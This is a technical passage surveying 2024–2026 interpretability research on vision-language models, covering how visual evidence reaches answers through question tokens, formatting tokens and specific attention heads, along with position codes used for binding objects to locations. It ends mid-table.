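Salazar and colleagues found that blocking the direct pathway did almost no harm to recognition, although we might expect it to if recognition normally uses that pathway. To test whether the question's tokens contain enough evidence by themselves, they also replaced the image with random noise and copied the question's vectors from a run on the real image. The table gives the results of all these experiments for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers blocked a route in every layer.

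| Task and images | Answers that follow the patched question | Accuracy with a noise image and copied question vectors | Image to last token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, shapes | 98.0% | 100% | 0 | −10.5 | 0 |
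| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Localization, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

With a noise image, the model could still use the question's vectors to name 81.9% of the objects in photographs. With a plain black or white image the figure was 91.7%, so the noise probably interfered a little. The question's tokens had therefore collected the object's identity, even though the model normally gave it little weight. The model followed the image tokens when they showed a different object, but noise provided no competing evidence.

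The same fallback can explain the knockout result. If the last token can't get "banana" from the image tokens, it can get the word from the question tokens instead, so accuracy stays the same. Knockout tests whether the model needs a route, and patching into a run with a noise image tests whether the question tokens' vectors are sufficient without the real image. Patching between two real images tests which route the model uses when both are available.

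Some visual evidence can also reach the answer without passing through the question text. For relations shown in drawings, 98% of answers followed the patched question, yet blocking the image from the question lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. Accuracy fell much more for photographs, but it was still about 50%, compared with 26% without an image, so some evidence about relations was still reaching the answer.

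#### Tokens that belong to neither group

Salazar and colleagues did not block or patch the formatting tokens. Some of these, including the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's, come between the question and the last token and can attend to both the image and the question. When Salazar and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the question, a formatting token could still have carried information from the question to the last token. They offer this and a return to the direct pathway as two possible explanations for why that knockout had so little effect.

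The same gap makes the direct pathway less certain. When the last token is blocked from the image, image information can still reach it through the formatting tokens, so the unchanged accuracy in recognition doesn't prove that the model fell back on the question. The patching results show that the identity bypasses the question's words, but they don't rule out that it passes briefly through a formatting token in normal use. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a stricter knockout that blocks the header of the model's turn from the image, along with the answer that follows. Repeating the recognition experiment with this knockout would help separate the two explanations.

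#### Results that do not fit neatly

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the flow from the image tokens to the question tokens lowered accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the score without an image. Patching, however, had indicated that the model used the direct pathway for this task. One possible explanation is that the question tokens also collect information that both images in a pair share, such as the presence of a single shape on a white background. Patching can't detect this shared information because it is the same in both runs, but knockout removes it. InternVL2-76B's replies that it could not describe images might have a similar cause.

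Neo and colleagues' result is also not fully explained. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct pathway in LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on shapes fell by only half a point. They do not report the same knockout for this model on Neo and colleagues' photographs, so the disagreement could come from the images or from which tokens each team blocked.

Most of these answers are one word long. Salazar and colleagues also supplied the start of a longer answer, such as "The mug is located at the", and found the same routes for the next word. This is a useful check, but the model did not have to write the sentence itself. In Kaduri and colleagues' experiments, generated descriptions lost many details when their words could not attend to the image, so the fallback that preserves a one-word answer may not be enough for a paragraph.

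Salazar and colleagues also treated all the question's words as one group. Their experiments can't show whether the evidence about a banana collects at "banana", at "colour" or at the question mark, or which attention heads move it there. A later section covers the heads.

### A single token between the image and the text

In some models, one formatting token carries most of the visual evidence. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared six model families. Chameleon and Emu3 are native multimodal models, trained from scratch to generate both text and images. The other four, LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, build on existing language models. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image.

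The team showed the models 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by the words "This animal is a". To find a token that might carry the animal's identity to the text, they looked for one that the text attended to strongly and whose vector contained the identity. To measure whether a token's vector contained the identity, they took the 30 photographs whose vectors at that token were most similar to a given photograph's and calculated the share that showed the same kind of animal.

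In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image in layers 2 to 6, and more than 15% in the second half of the model. The share of neighbours with the same animal rose above 0.4 at this token and stayed high, but it declined at the ordinary image tokens after about layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, the share was above 0.4 at the image tokens and below 0.1 at the end-of-image token in later layers.

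Attention alone would have led to the wrong token. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last token of the image itself received between 66% and 86% of the attention, but images with similar representations at that token almost never showed the same animal. This token resembles the attention sinks in other VLMs.

Interventions confirmed the role of the end-of-image token. When the text could not attend to it, Chameleon and Emu3 did much worse at classifying images, answering questions and writing captions. Blocking attention to this one token hurt captions more than blocking attention to all the image tokens. Editing the token's vector also changed what the generated text described. Unlike Qwen3-VL in its recognition task, these models apparently had no adequate alternative route.

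It is unclear which feature of these two models produces the gate. Image generation alone can't be the cause, because Janus and VILA-U also generate images but spread the transfer over many image tokens. Training from scratch is a plausible cause, but two model families are a small sample, and Serra and colleagues had to fine-tune Emu3 before it could perform both kinds of task. They also propose a form of fine-tuning that spreads the transfer over many image tokens, which suggests that the architecture doesn't make the gate inevitable.

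Because of the gate, the result of a knockout can depend heavily on which tokens each group includes. Salazar and colleagues left the tokens that mark the start and end of an image out of both of their groups. In Chameleon, leaving them out would keep the main route open during a knockout. The low identity scores in LLaVA-OneVision suggest that the omission is less likely to matter in models built on an existing language model, but nobody has shown that it is harmless in Qwen3-VL.

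### Videos and written options

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) applied knockout to videos. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B 16 frames from a video, the instruction "Choose the correct description" and two sentences in Italian. The sentences differed in one detail, as in "The girl is upset because of a cockroach" and "The girl is upset because of a loud noise". The 100 videos had 4,800 such pairs, divided equally among spatial, causal and temporal differences.

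To score a pair, the team placed each sentence in turn in the position of the model's answer and calculated

Δ = log P(correct sentence) − log P(altered sentence)

A positive Δ counts as a correct choice. They then blocked either the entire prompt text (the instruction and both options) or the answer from attending to the video in all layers. The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

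| Model and difference | Accuracy without video | Accuracy with video | Video to prompt text blocked | Video to answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | 54% | 67% | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, causal | 62% | 81% | −15.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, temporal | 39% | 43% | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | 55% | 68% | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, causal | 66% | 81% | −12.6 | +0.2 |
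| LLaVA-OneVision, temporal | 38% | 44% | −10.6 | −1.0 |

For spatial and causal differences, blocking the prompt text removed roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy the video had added. The options accounted for nearly all of this, since blocking only the instruction changed accuracy by less than one point. Within the options, nouns were consistently among the words that depended most on the video. In LLaVA-OneVision, the effects were often largest at the words that distinguished the two sentences, such as "cockroach".

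Testa and colleagues conclude that visual information reaches the decision through the text rather than directly. Their results strongly support the claim that the answer options matter, but the small effect of blocking the answer's direct access to the video shows only that the models could choose without it. The task also favours text mediation, because the prompt contains every sentence that the model has to score. Salazar and colleagues found that even a list of single words could draw recognition towards the text. The models might therefore use another route for an open-ended question about the same video. Patching between two videos would show which route they normally use.

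The temporal results are less informative about routes, because the scoring method itself seems to have caused many errors. Both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, even with the video. Accuracy rose to 77% for Qwen2.5-VL and 73% for LLaVA-OneVision when they instead had to reply with the letter A or B. Much of the difference came from particular words. When the temporal marker was "while", as in about a third of the pairs, the models preferred the correct sentence only 13% and 17% of the time with the video, and 12% and 25% without it. Their preference for certain wordings apparently outweighed whatever the video contributed.

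## Tracing how objects are tied to their positions

Suppose an image shows a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the question is "What colour is the square to the left of the green square?" To answer, the model has to keep track of which colour is in which place. Researchers call this the binding problem. A list of the three colours and the three places is not enough, because the same list would fit an image with the red and blue squares swapped.

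A model could solve the task with position codes, which are internal signals for an object's position among other objects, regardless of what the object is. The model would compute the position code of the square in question, then use it to look up the square's colour.

### Completing a description

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, found evidence of such codes in seven VLMs from the Qwen and LLaVA families. They showed each model an image of coloured shapes and an unfinished sentence that described all but one of them, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". They propose that the model completes the sentence in three steps:

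1. At the words for each described object, it retrieves that object's position code from the image tokens.
2. At the last token, it selects the code of the object that the sentence has not mentioned.
3. It uses the selected code to retrieve the missing object's colour and shape.

In Qwen2-VL, the vectors at the described objects reflected position best in layers 14 to 17. The last token's vector reflected the missing object's position best in layers 18 to 21, and that object's colour and shape best in layers 23 to 26.

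To test whether the model uses these codes, the team made pairs of images in which two objects exchanged places. For example, both images show an orange triangle and a purple one, and the sentence mentions the orange one, so the correct completion is "purple triangle" in both cases. The team then copied the output of single attention heads at the last token from one run into the other. If a head carried the colour, the answer would stay the same. If it carried a position, the copied code would now match the place of the orange triangle. Copying certain heads, mostly in layers 18 and 19, did push the model towards "orange". (The next section covers these heads.)

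The team also edited the codes in photorealistic images of two coloured animals, subtracting one animal's code and adding the other's. This switched the answer to the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases for every model and step. These are the best results from many combinations of strength and number of heads, so they probably overstate how well a single fixed setting would work.

### Position codes on the question's words

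In a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the words "dog" and "cat" seem to acquire position codes too. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran models on photographs and their mirror images, then copied only the object words' vectors from the mirrored run into the original run. This shifted the answer only when the vectors were copied in a narrow band of middle layers. The result fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that evidence about relations passes through the question's tokens.

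To isolate the codes, Kang and colleagues placed objects at each of 16 points on a four-by-four grid. Let φ(o, p) be the vector of the word for object o when the object is at point p, and φ̄(o) its average over all 16 points. Then

code(p) = average over objects of [φ(o, p) − φ̄(o)]

Subtracting the average for "dog" removes what the word contributes regardless of the dog's position and leaves what varies with position. Averaging over many objects removes most of what is specific to dogs.

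The paper also sketches how attention could write such a code. Suppose a head at the word "dog" attends only to the image token at the dog's place. That token's vector is roughly s + Pψ(p), where s is the content, ψ(p) is a signal for the place and P is a matrix that maps this signal into the model's space. The head multiplies the vector by its value and output matrices and adds the result to the word. Since s is the same wherever the dog is, it cancels when we subtract the average:

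code(p) ≈ W_O W_V P [ψ(p) − ψ̄]

The word's code would then be a linear copy of a position signal the image token already had. When Kang and colleagues tested this, a linear map from the models' position encodings explained about 85% of the variation in the codes. The derivation ignores MLP layers and imperfect attention, and they offer it only as an intuition.

They then tested the codes on photographs in 11 VLMs, subtracting the code for an object's side of the image and adding the code for the opposite side. This reversed the model's preference between the two possible answers in about 64% of cases for the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length, so the direction of the code clearly matters. But they scaled each code to five times the length of the word's own vector and reported the three layers where steering worked best, so the result is weak evidence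 of how strongly the codes act in a normal run.

Colour words may also carry position codes. In 100 pairs of images, two objects stayed in place but swapped colours. Copying the vectors of the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer much more than copying those of other words. Kang and colleagues infer that the word "red" stores the position where red appears, and that the model matches this to the object's position. But swapping the colours also changed which object was red, so the colour word could have stored the object's identity instead of its position.

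### Position first, colour later

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) separated position from colour with a single patching experiment on Qwen2-VL-7B, which has a 28-layer backbone. In the original run, the model sees red, green and blue squares and completes "The color of the square to the left of the green square is" with "red". The second run uses different colours and the opposite direction. For example, the model sees brown, grey and black squares and has to answer "black" for the square to the right of the grey one.

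The team copied the last token's vector from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time. Each possible content of that vector predicts a different answer:

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer in the original run | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The third position |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour from the second image |

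"Black" can only come from the second image, because the original has no black square. "Blue" is not the correct answer in either run. It appears only if the copied vector supplies a position and the later layers look up the colour at that position in the original image. The stages came in the same order in all five models the team tested, although the layers differed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the vector carried position in layers 22 to 25 of 36.

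The copied vector might also produce "blue" by carrying the direction in the second question, with no position code for the square. This is possible because the reference square is always in the middle, so "third from the left" and "to the right of the reference square" always pick out the same square. Assouel and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation less likely, because they found a position signal at the last token in almost the same layers of Qwen2-VL using sentences with no direction words.

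### Strips of background

To find out where the position codes originate, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each object's image tokens at the connector's output as left, middle or right. After training on 90 images, the probes were almost perfect on 30 new ones. When the team applied them to background tokens, the predictions formed vertical strips, with the tokens above and below each square getting that square's label.

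Cui and colleagues take the strips as a sign that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects. But a token that encoded only its own column would produce the same strips, even in an empty image. In Gemma-3-4B, whose encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the input, the strips were present before the first attention layer, when no background patch could have received information about the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which supplies positions only through attention, the strips formed over the first five to ten encoder layers.

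The squares' own tokens record both order and location. The team shifted the row of squares so that one spot held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on both layouts classified the squares with more than 99% accuracy by encoder layer 10 in both models, which it could not have done from location alone. A probe trained on one layout did poorly on the other, so the vectors also contained location.

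For the causal test, Cui and colleagues used an image with red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second image with red and blue exchanged. They replaced the vectors for the first image's left strip, which contains the red square, with those for the second image's right strip, which also contains a red square. They did the same for the blue squares. Each place kept its colour, but the red square's vectors now came from the right side of an image. When asked for the colour to the left of green, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "blue" instead of "red". This happened when they replaced the strips at the backbone's input or at any layer up to about 24. Replacing only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer.

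This result shows that the object's tokens alone don't determine the position the model uses. It is less clear how much background is needed. Each square covers four tokens, while each strip is four columns wide. If the strips run the full height of the 12-by-12 grid, replacing two of them replaces 96 of the image's 144 tokens. The strips also include the squares, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the background alone would be enough.

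Assouel and colleagues concluded instead that position codes are in the object's own image tokens. When they moved the keys of each object's tokens towards the other object's code, the models tended to report the wrong object's colour. However, they used twice the average difference between the codes and applied it directly in the layers that retrieve colours and shapes. The two results are compatible if a code on the object's tokens can override the codes in the background only when it is unusually strong.

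### A substitute inside the backbone

Cui and colleagues next removed the encoder's position information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing.

The team then repeated the swap with only the squares' tokens. This time the answer changed, but only for swaps in layers 11 to 20. The backbone had apparently built its own position code in the objects' tokens, perhaps from the information it has about each token's place in the sequence. The code mostly reflected the order of the objects, not their location in the image.

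The substitute is weaker than the encoder's code, as the lower accuracy shows. Its role in a normal run is uncertain, because the experiment detects it only after removing the encoder's code, and only in pairs that the impaired model still answers correctly.

Two other models behaved differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing strips had no effect at the backbone's input but did from layer 1 onwards, as we would expect, because this model also adds encoder features in its first backbone layers. In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same range in which swapping the squares worked after the encoder's position information was gone. Pixtral seems to rely mainly on the backbone's position code, which may explain why it answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

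### Drawing a box around an object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 for the coordinates of a box around a named object. They used 2,248 objects in photographs and kept only those that the models recognised in the original photograph but not after an image editor had removed them. To score a box, they divided the area it shared with the correct box by the total area covered by the two boxes. The table gives the percentage of boxes whose ratio passed a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

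| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced with an average token | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Similar number of random tokens replaced | 35.1 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The models needed the object's own tokens. In another test, the team copied random tokens from inside the object into a border one or two tokens wide around it. The predicted boxes grew by about the same amount, even though the copied tokens were out of order (an eye might appear below a mouth). Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the object's tokens act as a container that defines the object's extent, and that their arrangement inside it hardly matters.

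The shuffling results support this for the LLaVA models but not for InternVL, whose score almost halved when the team shuffled the tokens within the object. The paper describes the drop as slight, which fits only the LLaVA models. One possible reason for the difference is that InternVL's boxes were more precise to begin with, so small shifts in their edges would push more of them below the strictest threshold.

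InternVL receives both a small version of the whole image and enlarged sections of it. Replacing the object's tokens only in the small version lowered the score by 36.4 points, and replacing them only in the enlarged sections lowered it by 9.7. The small version therefore contributes more to the box, although the enlarged sections matter a lot for small objects.

#### Which heads contribute to the box

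To measure each attention head's contribution, the team ran the model on the original photograph and on the version without the object, then copied the head's output from the first run into the second. They scored the effect with a version of the restoration score that uses perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the correct answer) instead of probability. A head scores 1 if copying its output closes the whole perplexity gap between the two runs. Most heads scored close to zero. The highest scores were in layers 11 to 16 in the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 in InternVL. Disabling the highest-scoring heads harmed localization far more than disabling the same number of low-scoring heads.

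Disabling the heads that mattered most for recognizing an object also harmed localization. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies the object and then determines its extent, and that the two tasks use largely different heads. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 of the top 50 heads for recognition were also in the top 50 for localization. With 1,024 heads in the backbone, we would expect an overlap of only two or three by chance. The shared heads could account for some of the harm to localization, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that identification comes first.

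### Different tasks or different models?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also conclude that the language model reconstructs positions rather than relying on the vision encoder's, which conflicts with Cui and colleagues' main result. They trained probes to read each token's row and column. The probes did well in early encoder layers but poorly by the last one, and at the connector's output only the corners of the image remained easy to identify. Accuracy rose again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 or 13 in LLaVA and layer 7 in InternVL. They suggest that the language model uses the corners to infer where each row ends, but they did not remove the corner signals to test this.

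The results may conflict partly because the probes required different levels of precision. LLaVA's image tokens form a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns, while Cui and colleagues' probes only had to distinguish left, middle and right. A vector could lose information about its exact column and still encode which third of the image it came from.

The tasks also need different information. To draw a box, the model needs to know where the object's edges are, which it can get from the places of the object's tokens in the sequence. To answer a question about the square to the left of the green one, it needs the order of the objects. Shuffling all the tokens left almost no correct boxes, which suggests that boxes depend on the tokens' places. If they depended on position codes inside the tokens, shuffling should have done little harm, because each code would have moved with its token. In Qwen2-VL-7B,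 by contrast, the answer followed the codes in the swapped strips, although the red square was still on the left of the grid.

However, the two studies have no model in common, so the difference could come from the models rather than the tasks. Pixtral and Qwen2-VL differ even on the same questions about squares. Asking Qwen2-VL for a box around the red square after swapping the strips would help separate the two explanations. If the box moved to the right, both tasks would depend on the encoder's codes in that model. If it stayed on the left, the box task would not depend on them.

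### When binding fails

In a binding error, the model combines features from different objects in the image. It might report a red circle when the image shows a red square and a blue circle. Such errors become more common when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared images in which every object had its own colour and shape with images that contained, for instance, a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. The position codes were less accurate when objects shared features, both at the words for the described objects and at the last token.

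The team then tried to repair the codes. For each place in the grid, they averaged the outputs of the heads that select the missing object's position, using only cases where the model answered correctly about distinct objects. They inserted these averages when the model was processing objects with shared features.

| Model | Accuracy, distinct objects | Accuracy, shared features | Accuracy, shared features and inserted codes |
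|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

Inserting the codes recovered between about a tenth and a half of the lost accuracy. Poor position codes seem to contribute to binding errors, but the errors may begin earlier, because inserting the correct position at the last token would still help if the model had confused the red square with the red circle while reading the sentence. The remaining errors could come from retrieving the wrong features or from averaged codes that were too imprecise.

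Kang and colleagues found a similar connection in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. When these models confused left and right in photographs, the codes on the object words tended to put the objects in the wrong order. Inserting correct codes on those words at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4 percentage points. Llama was already more accurate, and inserting the codes raised its accuracy by at most about one point, in middle layers.

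LLaVA's improvement could mean that its vision encoder supplies wrong positions, as the paper suggests, or that the transfer from image tokens to text fails. Inserting a code on a word bypasses both steps, so the experiment can't tell which one failed. Changing the image tokens tests the encoder's contribution more directly, and Cui and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by amplifying the position codes in those tokens (see the later section on interventions).

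## Finding the attention heads and circuits that fetch visual evidence

Blocking or patching whole groups of tokens can show which route visual evidence takes to the answer, but not which attention heads carry it. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of its 36 layers. Researchers can pick the heads to study by which tokens they attend to. They can also replace each head's activity with its activity from another run, then pick the heads whose replacement changes the answer most.

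These methods can select different heads, because a head's output depends on the values it reads as well as on its attention weights. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the image tokens covering a banana, but those tokens' values contain no colour information, the head can't pass the banana's colour to later layers. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) draws this distinction for prompts with several images. Heads that pass its test for pointing at the right image don't necessarily pass its test for writing information about that image into the residual stream.

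### Choosing heads by where they look

In 2025, Seil Kang and colleagues used attention to select what they called localization heads. According to *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026), the method favours heads that give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it in a small area. The attention maps of three such heads were enough to draw a box around a described object, with no further training. This shows that the maps contain the object's location, but not that the model's answers depend on those heads.

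*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) adds a causal check. It compares several methods of scoring heads by masking each method's top-ranked heads and measuring how much localization worsens. It reports that a small share of heads, which it calls visual retrieval heads, accounts for much of this ability in several model families. Masking tests whether a model depends on these heads, but not whether they can change which part of the image it describes.

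Gandikota and Bau tested this with heads whose attention moves when the question changes. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each head, they calculated

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

where Aₖₖ is the share of the last token's attention that falls on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always gives 60% of its attention to the first panel scores only 0.1, while a head that gives 50% to whichever panel the question names scores 0.5. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. They make up 8.7% of the total, and the strongest are in layers 20 to 28.

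They then asked about the main event in the whole strip while preventing the gaze heads from attending to any panel except one. They tested 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn. A language model judged that 83.1% of the answers described the chosen panel, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random heads instead gave 14.6%, and redirecting all 1,152 heads made the output incoherent. When they switched the target every 50 tokens during a long description, the model soon began describing the new panel but kept numbering the panels 1, 2, 3.

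Localization heads also redirected the answers more often than chance, but less often than gaze heads. The localization method uses a single image and question, so it can select a head that attends to the same striking object regardless of the question.

The 83.1% is the peak accuracy, reached by redirecting 100 heads, and redirecting more lowered it. The intervention also stops these heads from attending to the other five panels. The experiment shows that gaze heads can determine what the model describes, but not how much they contribute without the intervention.

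The same heads also worked on everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. When the team directed these heads to one object's bounding box and asked the model what was there, it named the right object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they directed other heads. For small objects, the figures were 61.7% and 18.6%.

Among other models, Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5 reached between 63% and 69% on the comic strips, but LLaVA-1.5-13B reached only 39% and Bunny-3B 8%. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 70%, but this required redirecting 500 heads, about 12% of its total. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, since the encoders in the LLaVA models and Bunny stayed frozen during training. Ovis and Bunny use the same encoder, so the contrast between them gives this explanation some support, but they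 also differ in other ways.

### A task with five informative answers

Gaze heads seem to read a chosen part of the image. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) study how the model chooses that part. They designed a task in which the model's answer shows what a patched vector carried. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The model answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with the start of the reply, "Answer:", so the last token is the colon. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 98.9% of these questions right.

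Every experiment uses two runs with different images and questions. For example:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | Letter in the star? | A |
| Second | square, W | circle, X | heart, Y | star, Z | Letter in the heart? | Y |

The team copies something from the second run into the original run and reads the new answer. The table shows what each answer would mean.

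| Answer after the patch | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing that changes the answer |
| B | The request, "find the heart", which the model then applied to the original image |
| C | A pointer to panel 3, where the second run found its answer |
| D | The second image's layout, in which the star is in panel 4 |
| Y | The finished answer from the second run |

A patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce C repeatedly. The team couldn't have distinguished a request from a pointer if there had been only two possible answers, as in many earlier experiments.

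They first copied the last token's whole vector, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the answer almost always stayed A. From layers 23 to 29, the most common answer was C, which reached 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30, the answer was Y in at least 95% of cases. The last token therefore holds a pointer to a panel before it holds a letter. Cui and colleagues found the same order when they traced positions and colours in Qwen2-VL.

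To find the heads responsible, the team patched each of the 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs of runs and ranked them by their effect. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to patch together, then measured the result on 500 new pairs. As a control, they patched the same number of random heads from the same layers.

### Binding the question to a panel

The model computes the pointer at the shape word in the question, well before the last token. Copying the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 at this word changed the answer to C in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. The team calls these 16 heads binding heads because they connect the word "star" to the panel that contains one.

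Patching queries and keys separately shows how the heads make the connection. When the team copied only the queries of eight heads, the answer was B in 81.0% of cases, because the model looked for the heart in the original image. When they gave eight heads the keys of the second image instead, the answer was D in 83.1%, because the model still looked for the star but found it in panel 4. Copying both queries and keys gave C in 95.0%.

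The values matter much less. When the binding heads kept their own queries and keys but read the second image's values, the answer stayed A in 95.4% of cases. If these heads passed on the letter itself, the answer should have changed to W, the letter in panel 1 of the second image. Their output therefore specifies the answer's location rather than its content, much like the position codes in the previous section.

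These 16 heads can move the pointer, but the model can answer most questions correctly without them. When these heads and two related ones could not attend to the image, 84.9% of answers were still correct, compared with only 40.4% when no head at the shape word could attend to the image. The remaining heads evidently do some binding too, although each contributes less.

### Carrying the pointer to the last token

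The pointer then has to move from the shape word to the colon. To find the heads at the colon that collect it, the team changed the values each head read from the earlier text while leaving its queries and keys unchanged. They identified 16 of these "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23. Changing the values for these heads changed the answer to C in 87.5% of cases.

That patch might have carried something else from the second run, so the team also tested the connection between binding and relay heads directly. They first edited the original run by replacing only the binding heads' outputs with those from the second run. Then, in an unedited original run, they replaced only the relay heads' values at the shape word with those from the edited run. The model answered C in 89.0% of cases. When they instead kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads their original values, the answer returned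 to A in 99.8% of cases.

Blocking the relay heads from all the text left only 7.8% of answers correct, while blocking random heads left 99.8%. Picking a panel at random would get 25% correct, so the block may have disrupted the relay heads as well as removing the pointer.

Some of the pointer travels from the shape word to the colon through the tokens between them, most of which are formatting tokens. Blocking the direct path from the shape word to the colon left 99.7% of answers correct, and blocking the path from the shape word to the tokens in between left 90.6%. Blocking both left 25.3%, about what guessing would give.

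### Reading the letter and putting it into words

At the colon, the pointer determines where another group of heads attends. Copying the queries of 32 heads in layers 19 to 34 changed the answer to C in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. The team also calls these gaze heads, although it chose them by patching. When these heads kept their own queries but read the values of the second image, the answer was W in 93.7% of cases, so they carry the letter, unlike the binding heads.

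The circuit therefore combines the two pathways that Salazar and colleagues separated. The answer's location reaches the last token through the question's words, and the letter then comes directly from the image tokens.

These results also help explain why blocking the direct pathway often seems harmless. When no head at the colon could attend to the image, 98.5% of answers were still correct. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had already received information about the letter from the image, and the colon could get it from them. Surprisingly, blocking only the gaze heads reduced accuracy more, to 88.2%. When the team blocked both the gaze heads and the intermediate tokens from attending to the image, accuracy fell to 2.6%. At least in this task, then, information can bypass a knockout through formatting tokens, as suggested in the earlier discussion of routes.

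The team also tested whether the gaze heads retrieve a word or something more abstract. They used coloured shapes without letters and asked questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in four languages, then copied in the gaze heads' outputs from a run with a different image and language. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the other image's shape in the language of its own question, and the copied outputs never changed the language of the answer.

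Another 16 heads, in layers 19 to 35, supply the language of the answer. Copying their outputs switched the language in 95.3% of cases without changing the shape. That rate fell to 0.9% when the team kept the last three MLP layers at their original values, so those layers seem to produce the final word. These heads are not the only source of language, since setting their outputs to zero turned nearly all German answers into English but left every Chinese answer in Chinese.

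The 32 gaze heads seem to be specialised for reading single letters. When each panel contained a three-letter word and the question asked for that word, the values they read supplied the whole word in only 1.4% of cases. With small drawings of objects, copying their outputs switched the named object in 9.8% of cases, compared with 86.1% for 32 heads found by a new search. The binding and relay heads worked on the three-letter words without a new search, and also when the question named a colour or an animal. The steps that find the right place seem to be more general than the step that reads what is there.

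#### Locating a misreading

The team first tried the task with all 26 letters and found that Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes mistook Q for O or J for A. Most of its errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the image. In 97.6% of those cases, the gaze heads that Gandikota and Bau had published earlier were attending to the correct panel. The model had found the right place but misread the letter, so more attention there would probably not have helped. The errors don't show whether the encoder or the backbone caused them. The team avoided the problem by dropping five letters from the task.

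### Do attention and patching select the same heads?

Of the 32 gaze heads chosen by patching, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau chose by attention. We would expect about three by chance. Of the circuit's other heads, their list includes only four of the 16 relay heads, none of the 16 language heads, and three of the 18 heads involved in binding. Searching for heads that attend to the described region finds most of the heads that read the image at the last token, but misses most of the earlier steps.

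Even for reading, patching found a smaller and more effective set of heads. The published list came from comic strips, so Gandikota and colleagues also ranked heads by their gaze scores on the new task.

| How the heads were chosen | Number | Answer follows copied queries | Answer follows copied image values |
|---|---|---|---|
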